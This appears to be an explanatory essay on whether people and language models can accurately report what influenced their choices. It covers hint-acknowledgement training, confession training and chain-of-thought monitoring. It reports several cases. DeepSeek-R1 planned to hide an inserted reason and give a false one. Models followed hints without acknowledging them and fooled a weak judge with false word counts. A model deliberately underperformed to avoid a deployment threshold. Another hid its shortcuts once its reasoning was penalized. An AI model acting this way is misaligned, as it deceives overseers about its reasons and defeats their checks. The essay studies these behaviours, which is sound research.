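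Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences between 228 new explanations of real choices and 163 that followed an unnoticed swap. They counted hedges, pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns, among other things. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. But the researchers made more than 50 comparisons, so two or three should have looked significant by chance, and neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations. Similar measures did show more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so such measures can detect some kinds of difference.

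The 2005 paper raises the possibility that people normally invent their reasons, even for real choices. The similarity between explanations of real and swapped choices does not show this on its own, because a true explanation and an invented one can use the same words. Someone who chose a woman for her eyes and someone who never chose her can both say that she has nice eyes. But it does mean that tone, detail and confidence are poor guides to whether an explanation is true. A judge that reads only a model's explanation may face the same problem.

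The participants seem to have been mistaken rather than hiding what they had noticed. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people noticed something odd but were afraid to say so. The experimenters also described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had voiced no suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed, and many were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned that their own photographs had been swapped.

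### Asking how instead of why

People may remember more about a choice than they reveal when someone hands them a photograph and asks why they chose it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students. After most swaps, the experimenter asked the usual question. After the rest, the experimenter left the photograph face down and first spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall how they had made the choice.

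The students pictured the moment when they saw the two faces. The interviewer then asked what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer avoided suggesting anything about the faces and never asked why the students had made their choice, on the grounds that this question leads people to justify a choice instead of describing it.

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after the long interview (80%) and 16 of 48 after the usual question (33%). Some of these detections came only when the experimenter revealed the trick and let students search the photographs, so they may include guesses. The gap remains if we count only the cases where students noticed the swap at once or readily identified the photograph around the time of the reveal, which were 68% after the interview and 19% after the usual question.

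Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with guidance. Their experiment is better evidence that people can remember which face they chose. A student might remember the face and still be wrong about why she preferred it, as the shoppers were about the stockings they had picked.

The experiment also can't show which part of the interview helped. Students who had the interview spent far longer recalling the choice, answered different questions and did so before seeing the substitute. Students asked the usual question were already looking at the wrong face and could take reasons from it. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this could not have influenced the result because the transcripts contain no hints about the faces, but transcripts don't record nonverbal cues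 such as an expectant look.

### Thinking aloud and explaining later

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) explain why the timing of a report should matter. When people think aloud during a task, they voice information they are attending to and still have in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two". An experimenter might later ask her why she started with the units. If she never thought about it, she has to work out a likely reason.

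According to Ericsson and Simon, people gave inaccurate reports in other research because they were asked about things they had never attended to, so they had to infer their mental processes instead of remembering them. This fits the stocking experiment, since the shoppers had no reason to think about position. It also fits the results of guided questioning, because people choosing between two faces do attend to the faces and may be able to remember them.

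*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during a decision generally revealed more than reports made afterwards, including more about the steps leading to it. These fuller reports may not be more accurate. Thinking aloud can also change how people perform, so a report made at the time may describe a slightly different process from the one they would follow silently.

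A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than like a later explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer. The model can produce a later explanation without consulting what led to the answer. But even a chain of thought may omit parts of the prompt that affect the model.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked a Gemini model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Among other steps, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how human writers describe their work. They count a report as introspection only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause the report.

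### A reason inserted into the chain of thought

A later explanation is easier to check if we know what caused the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplied the cause themselves. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

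The researchers then inserted a first-person passage into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it. In an extreme version, the speaker refused to mention Einstein because he was human and the speaker hated humans. In a plausible version, the speaker proposed leaving him out because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The model continued reasoning from there and wrote its list.

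Three models produced 45,000 lists, answering each request 100 times without an inserted reason, 100 times with the extreme reason and 100 times with the plausible one. More than 99% of the lists produced without an inserted reason included the expected item. Hao and colleagues then asked 30,000 follow-up questions about why the model had not mentioned the expected item. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it gave the substance of the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

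Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only after lists that omitted the item, and in another that they asked it after every list with an inserted reason. The total of 30,000 suggests they asked it every time, because only about 24,700 lists omitted the item. A model that had included Einstein had nothing to disclose when the user asked why he was missing. The last column of the table therefore shows disclosure recalculated as a share of the lists that omitted the item, assuming the other lists produced no disclosures.

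| Model | Inserted reason | Lists omitting the item | Published disclosure rate | Disclosure as a share of omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 73.6% | 5.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 56.4% | 35.3% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 91.9% | 17.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 92.9% | 70.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 92.2% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 86.1% | 14.2% | 16% |

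The recalculation hardly changes the results for extreme reasons, which all three models rarely disclosed. But it suggests that DeepSeek-R1, like Qwen3-235B, disclosed a plausible reason in more than half of the cases where it had acted on one.

### Plausible reasons and shameful ones

All three models disclosed plausible reasons far more often than extreme ones, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory of plausible causes would predict. Hatred of humans is an unlikely reason for leaving a scientist off a list, so a model that looks for a likely reason will give a different one. For example, the models often gave variety of fields as their reason.

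A model could also give the plausible reason by guessing it. Someone who sees a list of famous drinks companies without Coca-Cola might suggest concerns about sugar, which was the inserted reason, but nobody would guess that the author of the list hated humans. A second model could explain the omission without seeing the reasoning, as in Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, to show how often guessing produces the inserted reason.

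However, the extreme reason is shameful as well as implausible. Developers train models not to express hatred, so a model might recognize the reason and decline to repeat it. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by testing reasons that have only one of these properties. For example, leaving out Einstein because his name has eight letters is absurd but harmless, while leaving out Coca-Cola because a rival paid for the list is shameful but believable. Models should disclose the bribe more often than the letter count if plausibility matters most, and less often if they are avoiding embarrassment.

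### Whether the models concealed the reason

Hao and colleagues write that models "conceal" the influence of the inserted reason. A model can conceal something only if it has the information and leaves it out, and Hao and colleagues do not report whether the earlier reasoning was still available when the follow-up question arrived. Chat software for reasoning models commonly removes earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. A model without that reasoning would see a list that lacked Einstein and a request to explain it, and could only make up a reason, as someone holding the wrong photograph would.

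At least some runs must have kept the reasoning, because one explanation that counted as disclosure describes an emotional instruction in the model's private thinking. Two full transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 also suggest this. In one, while reasoning about the follow-up question, the model recalls that it excluded Einstein out of resentment towards humanity. It writes "I can't reveal that irrational bias" and plans to say that his main work came before the 20th century, although it dates that work to 1905–1915. This can fairly be called concealment. In the other, the model calls the omission "intentionally provocative" and looks for a respectable justification that doesn't mention hatred. This case is harder to classify.

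These transcripts are weak evidence about the other runs. They began with an instruction telling the model that users could not see its thinking without its permission, which might encourage a model to keep its reasons to itself. Hao and colleagues do not say whether the main runs included this instruction. The inserted passage was also longer than the examples given for the main experiment, and it stated that the exclusion was the model's own decision.

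The reasoning that models write before answering the follow-up question is a better test. If it mentions the inserted reason but the answer gives another, the model had the information and withheld it. If it never mentions the inserted reason, the model more likely failed to use the information or did not have it. Hao and colleagues do not report how many cases of each kind they found, so their results show that models often gave other reasons, but not how often they concealed the inserted one.

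The scoring also makes it hard to tell a false explanation from a partial one. In one explanation, the model admitted that omitting Einstein was a deliberate and arguably flawed choice, but it gave a different reason, so the explanation did not count as disclosure. The admission was still partly right. The inserted passage contained an instruction to avoid Einstein as well as a reason for doing so, and the Qwen models omitted the item about as often with either reason. Perhaps the instruction caused most of the omissions and the stated hatred had very little effect. An evaluator could test this by inserting the instruction without any reason.

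Errors by the automated judge are a smaller concern, since its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three people on 93.6% of 500 explanations. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that their strict definition makes the published rates lower bounds.

### Signs of deception inside the model

Hao and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-8B while it explained its omissions. They used contrasting examples to find patterns associated with sycophantic, evil and dishonest behaviour, then measured how closely the activity during each explanation matched them. The highest correlations for any item were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. They interpret these correlations as a sign that non-disclosure is systematic.

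These are the highest values across many items, so they overstate the typical match. They were almost identical for extreme and plausible reasons, even though Qwen3-8B disclosed plausible reasons about 14 times as often. If the activity reflected concealment, it should have been weaker when the model concealed less. Hao and colleagues report no comparison with honest explanations, so the sycophancy pattern might appear whenever a model replies politely to a user who has questioned its work.

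Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related argument about tools that translate a model's internal activity into English. A description can contain enough information to identify an internal state but be wrong about what that state does. The better test is to change the state and see whether behaviour changes as expected. In one example they discuss, researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, and its answer to a question about a state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento. A similar test here would be to suppress the dishonesty pattern and check whether the model disclosed the inserted reason more often.

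### The timing and wording of the question

How much people report depends heavily on how the interviewer asks. In the 2005 experiment, the interview began with a general question about what participants thought of the experiment and became more specific. After the experimenters asked whether anything seemed odd, the interview had added only one swap to the 46 that participants had noticed at the time. The total rose to about 90 after the experimenters revealed the trick and let participants sort through the photographs, but this included cases in which participants also picked out photographs that had not been swapped.

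More pointed questions therefore tend to produce more true reports and more false ones. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, direct questions led people to credit the memorized word pairs but also to blame a power saw that had no detectable effect. The follow-up question to the models was much less direct. A model can answer "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" sensibly by explaining its list, without considering whether a particular passage influenced it. It would be more direct to ask whether the earlier reasoning contained an instruction to leave Einstein out.

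An evaluator who asks a model whether a hint influenced its answer should also ask in runs where the hint made no difference. Suppose a professor's opinion changed the answer in 100 runs and did not change it in another 100. These invented figures show what could happen with two wordings of the question.

| Question | Reports of influence when the hint changed the answer | Reports of influence when it did not | Share of reports that are correct |
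|---|---|---|---|
| What led you to this answer? | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Did the professor's opinion influence you? | 80 | 60 | 57% |

Asking directly reveals far more of the real influences, but a "yes" is much weaker evidence that the hint had an influence. An evaluator who tested only the runs in which the hint mattered would see the rise from 30 to 80 and miss the false reports of influence.

The source of a reason can also affect whether a model reveals it. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues put the same hateful instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln in either the user's message or the model's own reasoning. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model readily cited it as the reason for leaving Lincoln out. When it was in the model's reasoning, the model's explanation was that it had chosen presidents who fitted other themes. But repeating a user's instruction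 back to them reveals nothing new, so the first result is weak evidence of whether the model would disclose a reason the user had not seen.

An evaluator can separate the effects of wording and memory by copying a conversation just after the model answers and asking each copy a different question. This keeps one question from affecting the reply to another, a problem in the human experiments, where participants became suspicious after noticing their first swap. The evaluator could also remove the earlier reasoning from some of the copies. The model was probably guessing if both groups gave the inserted reason equally often, and probably reading it from the text if only the copies with the reasoning gave it.

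## Training people and models to report influences

A good question can draw out what a person or model already knows, but it can't supply missing knowledge. Training might do more by teaching them to notice an influence, report it or correct for it. Researchers have mostly tried to help people correct for influences, while much of the recent work on language models has tried to improve reporting.

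### Training people to correct their biases

Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, describe four strategies that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed in 1982. A trainer can warn people about a bias, tell them its direction, give them feedback on their judgments or coach them at length. Wilson and colleagues' warnings about anchors left out the size of the bias, which feedback could supply. Someone who learns that her last ten estimates were each about 300 too high has a reason to take 300 off the next one.

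In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a training video and a computer game. The 30-minute video explained anchoring and two other biases, showed people committing them and suggested remedies, such as considering a different anchor. In the game, players tried to clear their employer of a crime and made decisions that tested for the same biases. After each level, players learned how biased they had been and got more practice. The video produced medium-sized reductions in each bias and the game produced large ones, which conventionally means about 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which the benefits of such training lasted up to three months.

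Yoon and colleagues then tested whether people could learn by watching someone else play. In their first experiment, with 277 participants, each observer saw and heard another person's game live, including the feedback given to the player. Others played the game themselves, watched the video or took a five-minute break. Observers improved more than people who only practised on the test questions. Across the three experiments, watching could work as well as explanations did.

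Two shorter experiments taught people to average their own estimate with an adviser's. Watching someone use the rule and reading an explanation of it each led people to take more advice, and doing both had a larger effect. The combination improved accuracy only when an algorithm had chosen the advice to suit the rule. So the training taught people to use advice, but not to judge whether it deserved the weight they gave it.

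These results concern how well people correct their judgments. A player who learns to consider a second anchor may give a better estimate without knowing how much the first one had influenced her. Yoon and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize examples of the biases, but that differs from noticing a bias in oneself. Other training has reduced the bias blind spot, but people could show that improvement by admitting to more bias in general, without knowing which of their judgments it affected.

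In 2025, Adam Morris, who led the studies of people choosing homes and films, proposed a more direct approach, in which people practice attending to their own thinking, as in some kinds of meditation. People counting the passes in a basketball game often fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Morris suggests that people may overlook parts of their own decision-making for the same reason, because they are attending to the options and not to how they weigh them. If so, practice might make their reports more accurate.

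Nobody has yet tested this proposal. The home-choosing task would make a good test, since researchers could train half of the participants and see whether their reported weights matched their choices more closely than those of the untrained half. Even if the training worked, it would not show whether people can notice, by paying attention, influences such as the position of a pair of stockings, which the chooser may never have thought about.

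### When disclosure makes advice worse

An accurate report of an influence can also leave the recipient worse off. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in several jars, which they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had inspected the jars more closely suggested values. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator's answer was accurate and others more when it was high. They told some estimators about this conflict of interest, and the advisers knew whether the estimators had been told.

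| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high estimates, without disclosure | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high estimates, with disclosure | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4. Estimators discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, which wasn't enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have inflated their suggestions because they expected a discount, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

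Disclosing an influence therefore leaves someone else to correct for it, and that person needs to know its size just as much as the judge did. A patient who reads that a model gave weight to her doctor's suspicion still has to work out how confident the model would have been without it. It's unclear whether a model would exaggerate as the advisers did, since it has no fee at stake. But anyone who trains a model to disclose influences should check that it doesn't also start following them more.

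### Training a model to acknowledge hints

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a method they call verbalization fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model, to acknowledge hints. They first collected the model's answers to MMLU questions with and without a hint toward a wrong option. When the model had followed the hint without acknowledging it, they had Claude 4 Sonnet lightly edit the reasoning it had written without the hint, so that the reasoning gave the hinted answer and named the hint as the reason. When the hint had not changed the answer, they used the reasoning written without the hint, unedited. They then trained the model to imitate these texts.

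In one example, the model's original reasoning was that a federal court would strike down a state law restricting trade with companies active in Cuba. The edited version states that an earlier reply pointed to a different option and is drawing the model towards it, and gives that option as the answer.

The edited reasoning is invented, and it shows a hint overriding a sound analysis. The hint may not have worked that way, since hints can also change which considerations the model writes down. Turpin and colleagues started from the unhinted reasoning because they thought the hint had often distorted the hinted reasoning. The training therefore teaches the model to say that a hint mattered, but not necessarily to describe how.

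The training used only two hints, a black square beside an option and an earlier answer that the researchers had forced on the model. The model then went through reinforcement learning, modelled on Chen and colleagues' experiment, that rewarded hinted wrong answers on 90% of the questions. This stage used seven hints, including five that the model had not learned to acknowledge, such as the Stanford professor's opinion and leaked metadata. The reward depended only on the answer, so acknowledging a hint did not affect it.

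The researchers compared this model with two others. One went straight to reinforcement learning. The other first learned to resist hints through bias-augmented consistency training, in which it imitated, for every hinted question, its own reasoning without the hint. The table gives the results for the five hints left out of the first stage.

| First stage of training | Hints followed before and after reinforcement learning | Followed hints acknowledged before and after | Responses with unacknowledged hint-following, after |
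|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, then over 99% | 8%, then 11% | 88% |
| Resist hints | 2.5%, then over 99% | 4%, then 1% | 99% |
| Acknowledge hints | Slightly more than 10%, then over 99% | 43%, then 94% | 6% |

The last column is the share of all responses in which the model followed a hint and did not acknowledge it:

unacknowledged hint-following = (1 − acknowledgement rate) × rate of hint-following

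The fall from 88% to 6% comes entirely from better reporting. All three models ended up following nearly every hint, and learning to acknowledge hints did not make a model more accurate. Before reinforcement learning, training to resist hints had done better on this measure, with 2.5% against 6%, because it made the model follow fewer hints. That advantage disappeared once the model could earn rewards by following them. The model trained to report hints kept doing so because reporting did not reduce its reward.

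### Knowing when to acknowledge a hint

A model could reach a 94% acknowledgement rate by reporting that hints influenced every answer, so Turpin and colleagues also measured how often it did not report an influence when a hint had made no difference. They asked each question twice, with a hint toward a different option each time, and counted an influence only if the answer followed the hint both times. This excludes cases in which the hint matched the answer the model would have given anyway.

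Before reinforcement learning, the trained model correctly made no claim of influence in 97% of the cases without one, but it still missed more than half of the real influences. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of case was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. During reinforcement learning this average rose to 77%, then fell to 57% as the model came to acknowledge a hint almost every time. If it was catching 94% of real influences by then, the 57% average implies that it also claimed an influence in about 80% of the cases without one.

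Turpin and colleagues point out that always acknowledging the hint is the best policy when hints decide nearly every answer. In ordinary use, many answers don't depend on a hint, so always acknowledging it would do little to help readers identify the answers that do. The result at 77% is more encouraging because by then the model was catching more real influences and could still tell them apart from false ones fairly well.

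The acknowledgements also became less informative. Early on, the model often named both the hinted answer and the one its own analysis supported, so a reader could correct for the hint. By the end, it mostly wrote sentences such as "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." The judge counted these as acknowledgements even when it was unclear whether the model would have chosen C without the hint.

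Some statements appeared even when there was no hint. The model once wrote that it was biased towards one of the first options it had considered. It may have learned the phrase in training or been describing a real effect of the order of the options. An evaluator could test this by reordering the options and asking again.

The researchers also tested the models on three hints left out of both stages of training. After reinforcement learning on the other hints, the models followed these three about 70% of the time. The model trained to acknowledge hints acknowledged 74% of the ones it followed, so it followed a hint without acknowledging it in 15% of responses, compared with 63% and 66% for the other two models. This is good evidence that the training generalizes to new hints, though all of them were explicit additions to a multiple-choice prompt. A subtler influence, such as an applicant's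 name, would be harder to put into words.

Training models to acknowledge hints may have a drawback similar to the one seen with the advisers and the coin jars. Turpin and colleagues suggest that on harder tasks, where a model has to reason its way to a shortcut, teaching it to write about shortcuts may lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

### Describing preferences learned from choices

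Verbalization fine-tuning gives a model examples of reports to imitate. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could report influences without such examples. The method resembles the one coauthor Adam Morris used in his studies of people choosing homes.

Plunkett and colleagues invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of the same kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without giving the models the weights.

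The models learned the preferences well. When they made new choices for the characters, the weights that best explained those choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the computer had drawn. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights that best explained the models' choices. For the original models, which had not trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

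Next, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from less than 30%. The training also helped the models describe preferences that the researchers had not instilled, which suggests they had learned more than how to answer one kind of question.

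These figures approach the 0.80 and 0.86 that people achieved for homes, but the two tasks rule out different explanations. Because the weights were random, the model's reports could not have been based on long-standing tastes, a possibility the human studies could not exclude. But the human observers had seen every choice, whereas the original GPT-4o had seen none, so its failure shows only that nobody could guess the weights from common sense.

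The reports may also not be about the self. The models were playing Macbeth, so their reports could draw on information about a character, as a reader's description of someone in a novel does. Or the same training could have taught the models to choose flats with low ceilings and, independently, to say that low ceilings matter. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to know how the models produced their reports.

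### Reports that share a cause with the behaviour

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examine that last possibility. They call a report faithful if it matches the behaviour and grounded if the process it describes also gives rise to it. They repeated the task on open models from the Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest learned to describe the new preferences, and it did so late:

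| Stage of training (32-billion-parameter model) | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

So a model can act on a preference long before it can describe that preference, and can later describe it without any practice at reporting. However, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to report accurately without this delay.

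A language model processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues found that the preferences had moved to earlier layers by the later checkpoint. They suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use a preference only if it appears early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that normally failed at reporting did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

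They then estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the overlap on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. The overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. One would expect this difference if accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices.

The measure needs another test as a lie detector. Every accurate model in the comparison was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so the overlap may partly reflect how long the underlying model had trained. Comparing accurate and inaccurate models built on the same checkpoint would settle this.

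### Whether models know themselves better than others do

Nisbett and Wilson required people to report their influences more accurately than an observer could. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied a similar standard to models. They asked a model to predict, without writing out any reasoning, a property of its own answer to a prompt, such as whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even. Before training on this task, models did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

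The researchers then trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same examples, but the first model still predicted itself better. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too. However, self-prediction failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and did not carry over to related tests of self-knowledge.

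A model could pass this test by working out its answer internally and then checking whether the number was even. This would let it predict its behavior but not explain it. That ability could still help in a hint test, because a model that can predict its answers with and without the professor's opinion can report the difference the opinion makes. Christian and Mazor's results are discouraging, since asking GPT-4.1 for its blinded answer moved it further from that answer.

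*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises a different objection, that GPT-4o may predict Llama badly simply because it is a different kind of model. An identical twin might predict a person's choices better than a stranger does because the twins are alike, not because one has access to the other's mind. A fair test needs an observer that closely resembles the model under study.

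Song and colleagues ran such a test on 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed. For pairs of sentences that differ by one word, they measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce and asked the model which was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's.

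The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result. The models answered most grammar questions correctly, so they understood the task, but their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities (a kappa of about 0.25).

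The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But we can't treat the advantage in the earlier study as proof of privileged access until someone repeats that study with a near-copy of the model as the observer.

### Detecting an implanted thought

A newer kind of test changes a model's internal state and checks whether the model can report the change. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the researchers added the internal pattern for a concept, such as death or programming, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the pattern before asking the model whether anyone had inserted a concept. The text was the same whether or not they had added a pattern, so it gave the model no clue.

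When the researchers asked the question without further explanation, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an inserted concept and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. With some prompts, the researchers could also use the model's internal predictions to identify which of nine concepts they had inserted. These predictions were correct almost every time for programming but never for bread or cats.

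Even when the model denied the insertion, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to find strong signs of a "yes" in its intermediate layers, which faded in the last few layers. A model that denies an insertion may therefore still have information about it, like the students who didn't mention the memorized word pairs until someone asked about them.

The effect of the wording was hard to predict. With a vaguer question about whether a concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text raised accuracy to 84%, more than the document about introspection did. That document raised accuracy in Qwen but lowered it in Llama-3.3-70B, from 75% to 38%. Inserting a concept also changed the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty, though that is a weaker explanation for the ability to name the concept.

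Noticing an inserted concept is also only the first step in reporting an influence. The model would then have to know whether the concept had changed its answer, and the experiment included no question about that.

### Rewarding an honest confession

Developers can also train a model to report on its behaviour after it answers. OpenAI tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After each answer, the model wrote a separate report, called a confession, that listed the instructions it should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one and noted any doubts. A second model scored the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating could not lower the reward for the answer, so training gave the model no incentive to hide the cheating.

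In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, which helped fool a weak judge. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement. The same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions during training. The answers became better at fooling it, while the confessions became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure.

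*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a model that cheats on a task may still confess honestly. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. A confession that falsely denies the cheating might also trick the judge half of the time, but a model that cheated on purpose can admit it and point to the evidence. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than half of the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

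Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of responses. That figure counts all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of responses, but only 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%. The failures to confess came mostly from confusion, such as the model not realizing that it had made a mistake.

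That last finding matters for hints because the argument for honest confessions assumes that the model can identify what it did. A model that can't identify a hint's influence has no evidence of it to present. The judge, which also trains without the right answers, can assess only whether the account is convincing. It might then reward plausible reasons like those Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave. Evaluators could avoid this in hint tests by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint and giving the judge the result.

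The follow-up results fit this concern. Barak and colleagues tested whether confessions helped a monitor (another model that looks for signs of particular behaviour) detect the influence of hints and biases. In many cases, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought. The researchers weren't surprised, because a confession lists broken instructions, and following a hint may not break any.

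A model can also confess to an act without admitting why it did it. In one test, the prompt said that the developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model seemed to confess less often to underperforming on purpose. On inspection, in most of these confessions the model did admit that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

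In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) extended the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool whenever it covertly misbehaved, which cut undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. Like confessions, this improves detection, but someone still has to act on the report.

### Penalizing what a model writes

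Confessions and verbalization fine-tuning both let a model admit an influence without being penalized. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally did the reverse, applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

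According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

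To compare these percentages as counts, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number grew in proportion to the suspicious features, to 126.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so the 61% drop in wording must partly reflect briefer or vaguer mentions. Anyone who judged the run by its wording would have concluded that the model had improved a lot, when its behaviour was getting worse.

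The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to other training. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and Turpin and colleagues give the same advice based on earlier experiments at OpenAI.

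Penalties aren't the only reason models fail to acknowledge hints. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the model without any first stage of training left 89% of the hints it followed unacknowledged, although it faced no penalty for acknowledging them. Leaving the reasoning alone therefore preserves whatever openness a model already has without adding to it.

A developer using hint tests may mistakenly treat acknowledgements as the fault to remove. Suppose a model follows 200 hints and acknowledges 80 of them, then acknowledges only 20 after the developer penalizes acknowledgements. It might now follow 50 hints and acknowledge the same share as before, or it might follow 210 and leave most of them unacknowledged. The chains of thought would contain 20 acknowledgements either way, so the developer would have to ask the questions again without the hints to find out which had happened.
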